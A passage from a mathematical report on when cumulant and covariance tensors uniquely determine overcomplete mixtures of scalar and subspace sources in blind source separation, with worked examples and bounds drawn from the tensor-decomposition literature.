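Noise that is not Gaussian takes up part of the limit. The *Handbook of Blind Source Separation, Independent Component Analysis and Applications* treats independent noise at each sensor as a set of extra sources, by writing

$$x = \begin{pmatrix} A & I \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} s \\ v \end{pmatrix}.$$

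With ten measurements, the noise in $v$ uses ten of the 71 available directions at order four and leaves 61 for the sources. The columns of the identity matrix $I$ need not be random, because an invertible change of coordinates turns ten columns of a generic matrix into the identity without affecting uniqueness. If the noise is neither Gaussian nor a linear mixture of independent variables, the model fits only approximately, and the exact theorems do not apply.

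### Sources whose cumulant is zero

The cancellation that removes Gaussian noise can also remove a source. If $\lambda_j = 0$ at the chosen order, $a_j$ does not appear in the tensor. The decomposition may still be unique, and it gives the other $R-1$ columns correctly, but one cannot tell from the tensor that a column is missing.

The third-order cumulant of every symmetric source is zero, so the limit of 98,688 directions at $n = 768$ is irrelevant to a mixture of such sources. Fourth-order cumulants can be nonzero for symmetric sources, but the fourth-order cumulant is zero in the earlier example of a source that is zero with probability $2/3$ and plus or minus one otherwise. The sixth-order cumulant of that source is nonzero, so a sixth-order tensor would include it.

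Every non-Gaussian source whose moments are all finite has nonzero cumulants at infinitely many orders. Otherwise its cumulant generating function would be a polynomial, and the source would be Gaussian by Marcinkiewicz's theorem. But these orders may differ between sources, so a single cumulant tensor may not capture every source. Higher-order cumulants also require more finite moments. A Student $t$ distribution with five degrees of freedom, one of the source distributions in Wang and Seigal's tests, has a fourth cumulant but no sixth.

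Another way to recover a missing source is to differentiate $\psi_x$ at points other than zero. Comon and De Lathauwer describe this approach in the *Handbook of Blind Source Separation, Independent Component Analysis and Applications*. The third derivatives at a point $u$ form the tensor

$$\sum_{j=1}^R \psi_{s_j}'''(a_j^{\mathsf T}u)\; a_j \otimes a_j \otimes a_j .$$

It has the same directions as the third-order cumulant tensor but different weights, and the weights change with $u$. For the source with probability $2/3$ of being zero,

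$$\psi'''(t) = \frac{2\sin t\,(1-\cos t)}{(2+\cos t)^3}.$$

This is zero at $t = 0$, as symmetry requires, but about 0.047 at $t = 1$. Third derivatives away from the origin can therefore detect a source that the third- and fourth-order cumulant tensors both miss. Stacking the tensors for several values of $u$ gives a fourth-order array whose first three factors are the columns of $A$ and whose last factor contains the weights.

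## Recovering subspaces from covariances under many conditions

Several covariance matrices of the same measurements can often determine the mixing matrix if the source strengths change from one matrix to the next while the mixing stays the same. A single covariance matrix is not enough, because rotating the sources leaves it unchanged. This approach uses only second-order statistics, so the sources may be Gaussian, and it works for subspaces as well as single directions. Ten measurements can determine up to 36 planes, with 72 dimensions in total, but this requires at least 36 suitable covariance matrices.

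### Condition tensors

Suppose we record $x$ under $m$ conditions, such as time windows, experimental settings or classes of input. Let $C_k$ be the covariance matrix in condition $k$. Stacking $C_1, \dots, C_m$ gives an $n \times n \times m$ array, the condition tensor. If the sources are uncorrelated with one another in every condition, then

$$C_k = \sum_{r=1}^{R} A_r\, \Sigma_{r,k}\, A_r^{\mathsf T},$$

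where $\Sigma_{r,k}$ is the $L$-by-$L$ covariance matrix of source $r$ in condition $k$. This formula does not need independence between sources, and it allows any dependence inside a source.

Time lags can replace conditions. De Lathauwer and Castaing (2006), in *Second-Order Blind Identification of Underdetermined Mixtures*, stacked the covariances between $x$ and a delayed copy of $x$ for several delays. A scalar source contributes $a_ra_r^{\mathsf T}$ to each matrix, weighted by the source's autocovariance at that delay. Sources with different temporal patterns therefore have different weights.

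They tested this on Gaussian sources made by passing noise through different filters. In one experiment they mixed five sources into four measurements and used four lags and 10,000 samples. This was hard because the sources' autocovariances at those lags were too similar. With 12 lags and only 5,000 samples, they recovered the mixing matrix of five or six sources to about two digits. An existing algorithm, AC-DC, gave no reliable estimate in either experiment. They add that the same method works for sources whose strength changes over time, using covariances from different moments instead of different lags.

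### Types of block term

The form of a source's contribution depends on how the source changes across conditions. De Lathauwer's 2008 framework has several types of block term, three of which matter here.

The most general term, the rank-$(L,M,N)$ term, is a small $L \times M \times N$ core array multiplied along its three indices by matrices with $L$, $M$ and $N$ columns. A single such term is a Tucker decomposition, and a sum of terms with $L = M = N = 1$ is a CPD.

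A rank-$(L,L,1)$ term is simpler. Boussé, Debals and De Lathauwer, in *A Novel Deterministic Method for Large-Scale Blind Source Separation*, write a decomposition into such terms as

$$\sum_{r=1}^{R} (A_r B_r^{\mathsf T}) \otimes c_r ,$$

where $A_r$ and $B_r$ have $L$ linearly independent columns each and $c_r$ is a vector. Every slice of a term is a multiple of the same rank-$L$ matrix. In a rank-$(L,L,\cdot)$ term, the dot means that the third index is unrestricted. Its slices have the form $A_r D_{r,k} B_r^{\mathsf T}$, where $D_{r,k}$ can be a different $L$-by-$L$ matrix in every slice.

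For covariances, $B_r$ has the same column space as $A_r$, and the types correspond to different assumptions about the sources:

| What the conditions change | Covariance of source $r$ in condition $k$ | Type of term |
|---|---|---|
| Strength only | $c_{kr}\Sigma_r$ | $(L,L,1)$ |
| The proportions of $N$ fixed shapes | a combination of $N$ fixed matrices | $(L,L,N)$ |
| Strength and shape, without restriction | any covariance matrix $\Sigma_{r,k}$ | $(L,L,\cdot)$ |

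For example, a two-dimensional source might form a round cloud of points. If the cloud only grows or shrinks between conditions, it gives a rank-$(2,2,1)$ term. If it stretches into ellipses with different orientations, it gives a rank-$(2,2,\cdot)$ term.

When only the strengths change, the covariances are

$$C_k = \sum_{r=1}^{R} c_{kr} E_r, \qquad E_r = A_r\Sigma_r A_r^{\mathsf T}.$$

Each $E_r$ is a fixed matrix of rank $L$ whose column space is the subspace we want to recover. The vector $c_r = (c_{1r}, \dots, c_{mr})$, which we can call the profile of source $r$, lists the source's strength in each condition.

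A block term can also represent a scalar source instead of a subspace source. Boussé and colleagues decompose the raw recordings instead of covariances. In one simulation, they folded the 2,500 entries of each smooth mixing vector into a 50-by-50 matrix of rank two. Each block term then described one scalar source, with time as the third index. The method worked on Gaussian sources with as few as ten samples. The algebra is the same as for a condition tensor, but the rank measures the complexity of a mixing vector rather than the dimension of a source.

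### Two planes in four dimensions

The easiest case has four measurements and two planes that meet only at the origin. Suppose the second source has three times the variance in the second condition, while the first source stays the same:

$$C_1 = E_1 + E_2, \qquad C_2 = E_1 + 3E_2 .$$

The planes are the eigenspaces of $C_2C_1^{-1}$. To see this, take any vector $v$ in the first plane and let $u = C_1^{-1}v$, so that $E_1u + E_2u = v$. The vector $E_1u$ lies in the first plane and $E_2u$ in the second. Since $v$ is in the first plane and the planes share only the origin, $E_2u$ must be zero and $E_1u$ must equal $v$. Therefore

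$$C_2C_1^{-1}v = E_1u + 3E_2u = v .$$

For $v$ in the second plane, the same argument gives $C_2C_1^{-1}v = 3v$. The eigenvalues are 1 and 3, each occurring twice.

For a numerical example, let $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0,0)$ span the first plane and $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,1)$ the second, and let all the coordinates of the sources be uncorrelated with variance 1 in the first condition. Then

$$C_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2&0&1&0\\0&2&0&1\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4&0&3&0\\0&4&0&3\\3&0&3&0\\0&3&0&3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C_2C_1^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&2&0\\0&1&0&2\\0&0&3&0\\0&0&0&3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

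The eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1 have the form $(a,b,0,0)$, and those with eigenvalue 3 have the form $(a,b,a,b)$. These eigenspaces recover the two planes, even though the planes are not perpendicular and neither covariance matrix alone determines them.

Domanov and De Lathauwer (2018), in *On Uniqueness and Computation of the Decomposition of a Tensor*, restate a theorem of De Lathauwer that covers any number of subspaces. If all the columns of all the blocks are linearly independent and no two profiles are proportional, the decomposition is unique and an eigenvalue calculation finds it. The subspaces may have different dimensions, which are the multiplicities of the eigenvalues. Covariances from two conditions are enough. However, the columns of $R$ subspaces of dimension $L$ can be independent only if $RL \le n$, so the theorem excludes overcomplete mixtures.

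This method groups directions by profile, not by statistical dependence. In the example, four independent scalar sources would give the same covariances if two of them kept their variance and the other two tripled theirs. The planes would still correctly describe which directions vary together in strength, but each would contain two independent sources rather than one irreducible two-dimensional source. Adding more conditions may separate the two sources in a plane if their profiles differ under those conditions.

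### Sources that also change shape

If the conditions can change the shape of each source, two covariance matrices are no longer enough to identify any blocks. Any two invertible covariance matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$ can be written as $C_1 = WW^{\mathsf T}$ and $C_2 = WDW^{\mathsf T}$, where $D$ is diagonal. They are therefore always consistent with a mixture of $n$ uncorrelated scalar sources, and with any grouping of these sources into planes.

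Three or more matrices can show the blocks. Suppose that $RL = n$, so the blocks form an invertible matrix $N = (A_1, \dots, A_R)$, and $C_k = N D_k N^{\mathsf T}$ with every $D_k$ block diagonal. Finding $N$ from the matrices $C_k$ is called joint block diagonalization. One way to solve it is to look for all matrices $U$ with

$$U C_k = C_k U^{\mathsf T} \quad \text{for every } k .$$

Any matrix that multiplies each subspace by its own constant $\lambda_r$ satisfies these equations, because a constant commutes with any block. Domanov and De Lathauwer use the fact that three generic block-diagonal matrices allow no other solutions. The solutions then form a space whose dimension $R$ is the number of subspaces, and the eigenspaces of a randomly chosen solution are the subspaces.

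This result also requires linearly independent columns, so it solves the harder problem of changing shapes only when the mixture is not overcomplete.

### Subspaces that overlap

In an overcomplete mixture, the subspaces have too many dimensions to be independent of one another, so they can no longer all be eigenspaces. A small example has five measurements and two three-dimensional sources:

$$E_1 = \mathrm{diag}(1,1,1,0,0), \qquad E_2 = \mathrm{diag}(0,0,1,1,1).$$

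Both subspaces contain the third axis. With the same strengths as before,

$$C_1 = \mathrm{diag}(1,1,2,1,1), \qquad C_2 = \mathrm{diag}(1,1,4,3,3),$$

and the eigenvalues of $C_2C_1^{-1}$ are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. The eigenspaces have dimensions two, one and two, so none of them is one of the three-dimensional subspaces.

The subspaces can still be recovered by looking for low-rank linear combinations of $C_1$ and $C_2$. The combinations $C_2 - C_1 = 2E_2$ and $3C_1 - C_2 = 2E_1$ both have rank three. The only other singular combination, up to scale, is $C_2 - 2C_1 = \mathrm{diag}(-1,-1,0,1,1)$, which has rank four. Knowing that the covariances come from two sources of dimension three is therefore enough to identify both subspaces.

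That knowledge is essential because five scalar sources along the coordinate axes would fit the same two matrices exactly, with the middle source having variance 2 in the first condition and 4 in the second. As with a CPD, uniqueness rules out only other decompositions with no more terms, which here means those with at most two terms, each of rank at most three.

### Low-rank matrices in a span

The same idea works for more subspaces, provided that the $R$ profiles are linearly independent, which requires at least $R$ conditions. If we knew the strengths $c_{kr}$, we could solve the equations $C_k = \sum_r c_{kr}E_r$ for the matrices $E_r$. Even though the strengths are unknown, the equations imply that $C_1, \dots, C_m$ and $E_1, \dots, E_R$ span the same $R$-dimensional space of matrices. We can compute this space directly from the data, and the task is to find the matrices of rank $L$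 in it.

The decomposition is unique if the space contains no matrices of rank at most $L$ except multiples of $E_1, \dots, E_R$. This holds when the subspaces are independent, because combining two or more of the $E_r$ adds their ranks, which gives a rank above $L$. *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem* (2025) uses a version of this fact that also covers nonsymmetric matrices to find the lowest-rank matrices in a span. When the subspaces overlap, the ranks of the $E_r$ no longer add, so a different argument is needed.

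That argument comes from algebraic geometry. A line through two generic points of a curve in three-dimensional space normally misses the rest of the curve, if the curve does not lie in a plane. Ranestad, Seigal and Wang (2024), in *A Real Generalized Trisecant Trichotomy*, state the generalisation to higher dimensions. A variety is a set defined by polynomial equations. Take $R$ generic points on an irreducible variety that spans the whole space. As long as $R$ is not too large, their span meets the variety only at those points. For a variety that contains every multiple of each of its points, the condition is

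$$R \le \text{dimension of the space} - \text{dimension of the variety}.$$

Matrices of rank at most $L$ form a variety of this kind, because they are the matrices whose minors of size $L+1$ are all zero. The lemma therefore implies that the span of a few generic rank-$L$ matrices contains no other matrices of rank at most $L$.

To find out how many is a few, we need the dimension of this variety. A $J$-by-$K$ matrix of rank $L$ is a product $BC^{\mathsf T}$, where $B$ is $J$-by-$L$ and $C$ is $K$-by-$L$. The two factors have $(J+K)L$ entries, but replacing $B$ by $BG$ and $C$ by $CG^{-\mathsf T}$ leaves the product unchanged, which removes $L^2$ degrees of freedom. The dimension is therefore $(J+K-L)L$. Since all $J$-by-$K$ matrices form a space of dimension $JK$, the limit is

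$$R \le JK - (J+K-L)L = (J-L)(K-L).$$

Domanov and De Lathauwer prove that a generic decomposition into rank-$(L,L,1)$ terms is unique if this condition holds and the tensor has at least $R$ slices. For complex tensors with at least $R$ slices, the condition is also necessary, but for real tensors it is only known to be sufficient. Their proof uses a general theorem from their earlier paper, *Generic uniqueness of a structured matrix factorization* (2016), which relies on the trisecant lemma.

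The low-rank matrices can be hard to find even when they are known to be unique. *Finding a low-rank basis in a matrix subspace* (2015) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general. *Computing linear sections of varieties* (2022) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding them when the subspace is spanned by generic matrices of rank at most $r$ and its dimension does not exceed a certain bound.

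### The count for covariance matrices

With $J = K = n$, the bound would allow $(n-L)^2$ subspaces, or 64 planes for ten measurements, which is too many for covariances. The theorem assumes that $A_r$ and $B_r$ are chosen independently, but a covariance matrix is symmetric. Domanov and De Lathauwer warn that this kind of structure can make their generic bounds fail or allow better ones.

The right limit follows from applying the same lemma to symmetric matrices. It is a derivation from the 2016 theorem, not a quoted result. Symmetric $n$-by-$n$ matrices form a space of dimension $n(n+1)/2$. A covariance matrix of rank $L$ can be written as $BB^{\mathsf T}$ with an $n$-by-$L$ matrix $B$. This matrix has $nL$ entries, but rotating its columns changes nothing, which removes $L(L-1)/2$ degrees of freedom. The limit is therefore

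$$R \le \frac{n(n+1)}{2} - nL + \frac{L(L-1)}{2} = \frac{(n-L)(n-L+1)}{2}.$$

The other assumptions of the theorem also hold, because symmetric matrices of rank one span the space of symmetric matrices, scaling a matrix does not raise its rank, and generic profiles are linearly independent when there are at least $R$ conditions. Within the limit, uniqueness also holds for real matrices, as it did for cumulant tensors.

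For planes, the limit is 36 with ten measurements and 293,761 with 768. The smallest overcomplete case within this limit has four measurements and three planes, whose dimensions total six. Three conditions can determine the planes in this case.

When $L = 1$, the formula gives $n(n-1)/2$, the threshold for identifying one Gaussian source among scalar sources. Both problems depend on the same span of rank-one matrices. De Lathauwer and Castaing's 2006 paper lists limits for real scalar sources with at least as many covariances as sources. These limits agree with the formula for four, five and six measurements. For seven and eight measurements they are 20 and 26, while the formula gives 21 and 28. For two and three measurements they are one higher than the formula gives, as in the Gaussian problem.

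### Beyond the limit

One subspace above the limit, the span normally contains further matrices of rank $L$, at least over the complex numbers. A further matrix may still be useless as an alternative, because covariance matrices cannot have negative eigenvalues. Two planes in three dimensions are an example, since the limit for $n = 3$ and $L = 2$ is one. If

$$E_1 = \mathrm{diag}(1,1,0), \qquad E_2 = \mathrm{diag}(0,1,1),$$

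then $E_1 - E_2 = \mathrm{diag}(1,0,-1)$ also has rank two. No source can have this matrix as its covariance, since it would need a negative variance. The two planes are therefore still determined if we insist on valid covariances. With time lags this argument is not available, because a lagged covariance can be negative.

The same problem can occur below the limit if the subspaces are not generic. Two planes that share a line lie in a three-dimensional space no matter how large $n$ is, so some combination of their matrices again has rank two. Domanov and De Lathauwer give a general test for such cases. The decomposition can be unique only if every combination of two or more of the $E_r$ has a higher rank than each of the matrices it combines. When all the subspaces have the same dimension and the profiles are linearly independent, this condition is also sufficient, because the terms of any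 other decomposition would have to lie in the same span.

When the number of subspaces exceeds the limit by two or more, positivity no longer helps. The rank-$L$ matrices in the span then form continuous families that pass through each $E_r$. A short move along such a family changes the subspace but keeps the nonzero eigenvalues positive. If all the strengths are positive, small adjustments to them restore the original covariances. With ten measurements, 38 generic planes therefore have infinitely many alternatives that are also valid covariance models. Adding more conditions cannot rule them out.

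Real solutions are harder to count in the borderline case. Ranestad and colleagues have a version of the lemma that describes when extra intersections are real, but it applies only to smooth varieties. When $L$ is between 2 and $n-1$, the variety of matrices of rank at most $L$ is singular at matrices of lower rank, so it does not apply here.

Fewer planes can be recovered if the sources' covariances change shape between conditions. The covariance of a two-dimensional source has three free entries, so each plane then contributes a three-dimensional space of matrices instead of a single matrix. The space of symmetric 10-by-10 matrices has 55 dimensions, so at most 18 planes fit. Nineteen generic planes can reproduce every symmetric matrix, so one could tilt the planes slightly and compensate by changing the sources' covariances. The limit of 36 planes therefore depends on the assumption that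 conditions change only the sources' strengths.

### De Lathauwer's condition

An older result gives a much lower limit but needs no genericity assumption. It extends Kruskal's condition from columns to blocks, using the k'-rank of the partitioned matrix $A = (A_1, \dots, A_R)$. This is the largest number $k'$ such that any $k'$ blocks together have linearly independent columns. For three generic planes in four dimensions, the k'-rank is 2, because any two blocks together have four independent columns, but all three have six columns, which cannot be independent in four dimensions.

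Let $S$ be the $m$-by-$R$ matrix whose columns are the profiles, and let $k_S$ be its ordinary k-rank. As Domanov and De Lathauwer restate it for subspaces of equal dimension, De Lathauwer's condition becomes, for covariances,

$$k_S + 2k'_A \ge 2R + 2 .$$

This guarantees that the condition tensor determines the profiles. If the profiles are linearly independent, the tensor also determines the subspaces. The theorem still applies under symmetry, because it holds for any particular set of matrices that satisfies the inequality.

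For generic subspaces in an overcomplete mixture, $k'_A$ is $n/L$ rounded down. With at least $R$ conditions, the requirement becomes $R \le 2\lfloor n/L \rfloor - 2$. This limit is nearly twice the number of subspaces that fit without overlapping, but it grows only linearly with $n$, while the symmetric count grows quadratically.

| Dimensions per subspace | k'-rank limit, $n=10$ | Symmetric count, $n=10$ | k'-rank limit, $n=768$ | Symmetric count, $n=768$ |
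|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 18 | 45 | 1,534 | 294,528 |
| 2 | 8 | 36 | 766 | 293,761 |
| 5 | 2 | 15 | 304 | 291,466 |

Subspace dimension strongly affects the k'-rank limit because it determines how many blocks can be linearly independent. It hardly changes the symmetric count when $n$ is large.

### The price in conditions

The symmetric count is attainable only with as many linearly independent profiles as subspaces, so 36 planes need at least 36 conditions. At $n = 768$, the full count would need 293,761 conditions, nearly the number of distinct entries in a single covariance matrix (295,296). In practice, the number of conditions is a much tighter limit than $n$. By this argument, a study with 768 measurements and 100 conditions can determine at most 100 planes, although 384 would fit without overlap. An overcomplete mixture of planes would need at least 385 conditions. Larger subspaces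 lower this number, since 77 subspaces of dimension ten are already overcomplete.

Extra conditions help only if they change the sources' strengths in new ways. If every condition combines the same two patterns of strengths, the profiles span only two dimensions, and many conditions contain no more information than two. The covariances can partly reveal this problem. When there are more than enough conditions, the number of linearly independent matrices among $C_1, \dots, C_m$ equals the number of subspaces. De Lathauwer and Castaing use this to count scalar sources. But if every covariance matrix is linearly independent of the earlier ones, there may be more subspaces than conditions, or the sources may be changing shape.

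Sensitivity to noise is another drawback of using covariances. Gaussian noise disappears from higher-order cumulants, but it adds its own covariance matrix, usually of full rank, to every $C_k$. If the noise is the same in all conditions, subtracting $C_1$ from the other matrices removes it. The differences still have the form $\sum_r (c_{kr} - c_{1r})E_r$, so the method works as before, but it needs one more condition and the weights can be negative. With time lags, noise that is uncorrelated over time affects only the covariance at lag zero, which can be left out. If the noise changes between conditions in an unknown way, neither remedy works, and the decomposition is only approximate.

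Fewer conditions than subspaces can suffice when the mixture is only slightly overcomplete. Another of Domanov and De Lathauwer's results applies when $n \ge (R-1)L + 1$, so the total dimension of the sources can exceed the number of measurements by up to $L-1$. Three conditions with generic strengths are then enough to determine three or more generic subspaces, and an eigenvalue calculation recovers them. For example, three covariance matrices of nine measurements can determine five planes, whose dimensions add up to ten.

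When a mixture is more strongly overcomplete, a small number of conditions may determine the profiles but not the subspaces. With ten measurements and six conditions, the k'-rank condition guarantees that the profiles of seven planes are identifiable, but not that the planes themselves are, because seven profiles over six conditions cannot be linearly independent.

Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of entries only partly settles such cases. *On partial and generic uniqueness of block term tensor decompositions* (Yang, 2013) shows that a generic complex decomposition has infinitely many alternatives if there are more unknowns than entries. However, having fewer unknowns than entries does not guarantee finitely many solutions. Domanov and De Lathauwer consider two 8-by-7 matrices, each a different combination of the same three generic matrices of rank three. The model has 111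 parameters and the data have 112 entries, yet there is a family of solutions with at least two free parameters. All the solutions have the same strengths, but the rank-three matrices differ.

Additional sensors on one side of the matrix can replace conditions. Domanov and De Lathauwer illustrate this with an $8 \times 8 \times 50$ tensor that is a sum of $R-1$ rank-one terms and one term built from a matrix of rank two. Their result guarantees a unique decomposition for $R$ up to 48, compared with 8 for earlier results. Their eigenvalue method can compute the decomposition for $R$ up to 39, compared with 7 for earlier eigenvalue methods.

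This example has eight conditions, and each slice is an 8-by-50 matrix, which could hold the covariances between eight sensors and 50 others. The theorem behind the number 48 requires the total dimension of the sources to be at most $(8-1)(8-1) = 49$ and also at most 50, the number of sensors in the second group. The total dimension can therefore exceed the number of conditions and the number of sensors in the first group, but not the number in the second. An ordinary covariance matrix has the same $n$ sensors on both sides, so the theorem limits the total dimension to $n$ and cannot cover an overcomplete mixture.

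Fifty covariance matrices of eight measurements would also form an $8 \times 8 \times 50$ tensor, but a different limit applies because the matrices are symmetric. The symmetric count allows 28 scalar sources or 21 planes, and 50 conditions provide enough profiles for either.

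## Recovering subspaces from one cumulant tensor

A single fourth-order cumulant tensor can determine subspaces even if conditions never change. For ten measurements, two general theorems together guarantee that it determines up to 12 generic planes, and a parameter count rules out more than 34. For 768 measurements, the guaranteed number and the upper limit are both about 9.5 million. Some natural sources, such as a point moving on a circle, are not generic and need a separate argument.

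### Blocks as polynomials

Polynomials are easier to handle here than arrays. For a vector $t$ of $n$ numbers, let $f(t) = \kappa_4(t^{\mathsf T}x)$ be the fourth cumulant of the scalar $t^{\mathsf T}x$. This is a quartic, meaning a polynomial whose terms all have degree four, and its coefficients are the entries of the cumulant tensor multiplied by fixed constants. Under the subspace model, $t^{\mathsf T}x$ is a sum of the independent scalars $(A_r^{\mathsf T}t)^{\mathsf T}s_r$. Cumulants add over independent variables, so

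$$f(t) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} g_r(A_r^{\mathsf T}t), \qquad g_r(u) = \kappa_4(u^{\mathsf T}s_r).$$

Each $g_r$ is a quartic in only $L$ variables, so source $r$ contributes a polynomial that depends on $t$ through $L$ linear combinations, whose coefficients are the columns of $A_r$. A scalar source contributes a single fourth power, $\lambda_j(a_j^{\mathsf T}t)^4$.

*On minimal decompositions of low rank symmetric tensors* (2018) quotes a result that the number of variables a polynomial needs, after the best change of coordinates, equals the rank of its first catalecticant matrix. This matrix is the unfolding of the corresponding symmetric tensor along one index, up to repeated columns and constant factors. So a quartic that needs $L$ variables is the same as a symmetric tensor of multilinear rank $(L,L,L,L)$.

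The two planar sources from the beginning of the report show what the quartics look like. A pair equally likely to be $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$ gives

$$g(u) = -\tfrac14 u_1^4 - \tfrac32 u_1^2u_2^2 - \tfrac14 u_2^4 = -\tfrac18\left[(u_1+u_2)^4 + (u_1-u_2)^4\right].$$

The result is a sum of two fourth powers because this source is reducible to two independent scalars. A point uniformly distributed on the unit circle gives $-\tfrac38(u_1^2+u_2^2)^2$, which is not a sum of two fourth powers in any coordinates.

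Every quartic in $L$ variables is the fourth cumulant of some random vector. To construct such a vector, one can multiply a Gaussian density by $1 + \varepsilon b(y)$, where $b$ is a bounded function that leaves all moments up to order three unchanged and shifts the fourth moments in any chosen direction. Rescaling the vector then makes the shift any desired size. A theorem about generic quartics therefore applies to generic sources.

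### Counting parameters

Choosing an $L$-dimensional subspace of an $n$-dimensional space takes $L(n-L)$ numbers, and a quartic in $L$ variables has $\binom{L+3}{4}$ coefficients. One block therefore has

$$N = L(n-L) + \binom{L+3}{4}$$

parameters, while the tensor has $D = \binom{n+3}{4}$ distinct entries. For planes in ten dimensions, $N = 16 + 5 = 21$ and $D = 715$. Thirty-four planes have 714 parameters, just within the limit. Thirty-five have 735, so a generic mixture of 35 planes has infinitely many alternatives with the same fourth-order tensor.

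The count can be too optimistic. *Beyond Waring's problem for forms* (Carlini, 2005) gives a small example. Two generic quartics, each in two variables inside a space of three, have 14 parameters, but their sums form a set of only 13 dimensions because two planes in three dimensions share a line. If $\ell$ is the linear combination corresponding to that line, one can add any multiple of $\ell^4$ to the first block and subtract it from the second without changing the sum. This changes the sources' cumulants but not the planes.

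Larger blocks have more redundant parameters. With four measurements and three-dimensional sources, each block has 18 parameters, so two blocks have 36 and should be able to match almost every quartic, which has 35 coefficients. However, two three-dimensional subspaces of a four-dimensional space share a plane, and the five coefficients of a quartic on that plane can move between the blocks, which leaves only 31 effective parameters. Carlini proves in *Codimension one decompositions and Chow varieties* that three blocks are needed here. He also shows that the parameter count is almost always wrong for blocks using all but one of the variables, although it is almost always right for powers of linear forms.

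### Two theorems about sums of blocks

A guarantee requires a proof that such waste does not occur. This depends on the tangent space of each block, the set of directions in which the block's polynomial can move when its $N$ parameters change slightly. If the tangent spaces of $m$ generic blocks are linearly independent, no small change in one block can cancel changes in the others. Algebraic geometers then call the class of blocks $m$-nondefective, and a generic sum of $m$ blocks has only finitely many decompositions.

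Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti (2023), in *Nondefectivity of invariant secant varieties*, prove that a class of polynomials with $N$ parameters is $m$-nondefective whenever

$$m \le \frac{D}{N} - N .$$

The class must be irreducible, meaning that it is not a union of two smaller varieties. It must also contain every multiple of each of its members and be closed under invertible linear changes of the $n$ variables. Quartics in at most $L$ variables satisfy all three requirements.

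The proof adds generic blocks one at a time and tracks the dimension of the overlap between the sum of their tangent spaces and the tangent space of one further generic block. This dimension starts at zero and reaches $N$ when the sum fills the whole space of quartics. Suppose the overlap is nonzero at some step but does not grow when a block is added. Then exchanging any of the blocks for another generic one leaves the overlap unchanged, so every generic choice of blocks has these directions in common. The directions common to all choices form a subspace that every change of coordinates preserves. The only such subspaces are zero and the whole space of quartics, so the sum already fills the space. Once an overlap appears, it must therefore grow by at least one dimension per block until the space is full, which takes at most $N$ more blocks. Since filling the space takes at least $D/N$ blocks,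 there can be no overlap until the number of blocks is within $N$ of $D/N$.

To get from finitely many decompositions to one, we need a result of Massarenti and Mella (2022), in *Bronowski's conjecture and the identifiability of projective varieties*. They show that a generic sum of $h$ blocks has a unique decomposition if

- $(h+1)N \le D$,
- the class is $(h+1)$-nondefective, and
- the tangent space at a generic block determines the block, up to scale, among finitely many choices.

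The class must also be irreducible and span the whole space. Quartics in at most $L$ variables span it because they include all fourth powers.

The first inequality cannot be relaxed to $hN \le D$, although Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti restate it in that form. Massarenti and Mella's counterexample is the sum of nine sixth powers in three variables, one of the exceptions with two decompositions. Here $N = 3$ and $D = 28$, so nine terms satisfy the looser inequality but not the correct one. This error does not affect the combined result, since the bound $m \le D/N - N$ implies $mN \le D$.

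The argument for going from finitely many decompositions to a unique one appears in Casarotti and Mella (2019), *From non defectivity to identifiability*. Suppose a typical sum of $h$ blocks had a second decomposition. Rescaling the original blocks by different factors changes the sum, and so the second decomposition, but not the tangent spaces of the original blocks. The tangent spaces of the second decomposition's blocks always stay inside the span of those $h$ tangent spaces. That span therefore contains the tangent spaces of a continuous family of blocks, and one can show that adding one more generic block must produce an overlap. The main theorem of the 2019 paper does not cover planes, because it requires a smooth variety and the block variety is singular at every fourth power $\ell^4$, since the line from $\ell^4$ to any other fourth power stays in the variety. For ten measurements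 the theorem would also require more than 40 blocks, which the parameter count rules out.

Together, the two theorems guarantee uniqueness for up to $\lfloor D/N - N \rfloor - 1$ blocks. Neither paper treats subspace sources or states this bound, which comes from applying their theorems. *Nonlinear Algebra and Applications* (2021) describes the uniqueness of block term decompositions as less well studied than that of the CPD. Yang proves nondefectivity for general block terms without symmetry, but only when the subspace dimensions sum to at most the dimension of the ambient space, which excludes overcomplete mixtures.

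### Checking the tangent spaces

It remains to check that a block's tangent space determines the block. Let $y_1, \dots, y_L$ be the linear combinations on which the block $g$ depends, and complete them to a coordinate system with $z_1, \dots, z_{n-L}$. Changing the coefficients of $g$ adds an arbitrary quartic in the $y_i$. Tilting the subspace replaces $y_i$ by $y_i + \varepsilon z_k$, which to first order adds a multiple of $z_k\,\partial g/\partial y_i$. The tangent space therefore consists of all sums of

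- quartics in $y_1, \dots, y_L$, and
- products $z_k\,\partial g/\partial y_i$.

These account for $\binom{L+3}{4}$ and $L(n-L)$ dimensions, which add up to $N$. Yang's formula for tensors without symmetry has the same structure.

The subspace can be recovered first, from the fourth powers in the tangent space. Every element of the tangent space has degree at most one in the $z_k$. If a linear form $\ell$ involves any $z_k$, then $\ell^4$ has degree four in them and cannot lie in the tangent space. The fourth powers in the tangent space are therefore exactly those of linear combinations of $y_1, \dots, y_L$.

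Next, the elements of the form $z_1 \cdot c(y)$ reveal the span of the partial derivatives of $g$. The last step is to recover $g$ from that span. Take $L = 2$ and suppose another quartic $h$ has the same span, so that

$$h_1 = a g_1 + b g_2, \qquad h_2 = c g_1 + d g_2,$$

where subscripts denote partial derivatives. Differentiating the first equation by $y_2$ and the second by $y_1$ must give the same result, which means

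$$c\,g_{11} + (d-a)\,g_{12} - b\,g_{22} = 0 .$$

A quartic $g$ in two variables has three second derivatives. These lie in the three-dimensional space of quadratics in two variables, and for generic $g$ they are linearly independent. Hence $b = c = 0$ and $a = d$, so $h$ is a multiple of $g$.

The same calculation works for any larger $L$, because the $L(L+1)/2$ second derivatives of a generic quartic are linearly independent. It is a special case of a general theorem. *On homogeneous polynomials determined by their Jacobian ideal* (2014) explains that if a polynomial has no singularities, the span of its first derivatives determines it up to a constant factor, unless the polynomial splits into two parts with separate variables.

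The exceptional quartics $\alpha y_1^4 + \beta y_2^4$ have the same span of derivatives for all nonzero $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so their tangent spaces coincide. A source made of two independent scalars has a quartic of this form. Because the scalars are independent, one would not expect to find them grouped together in the tensor.

### What the guarantee is worth

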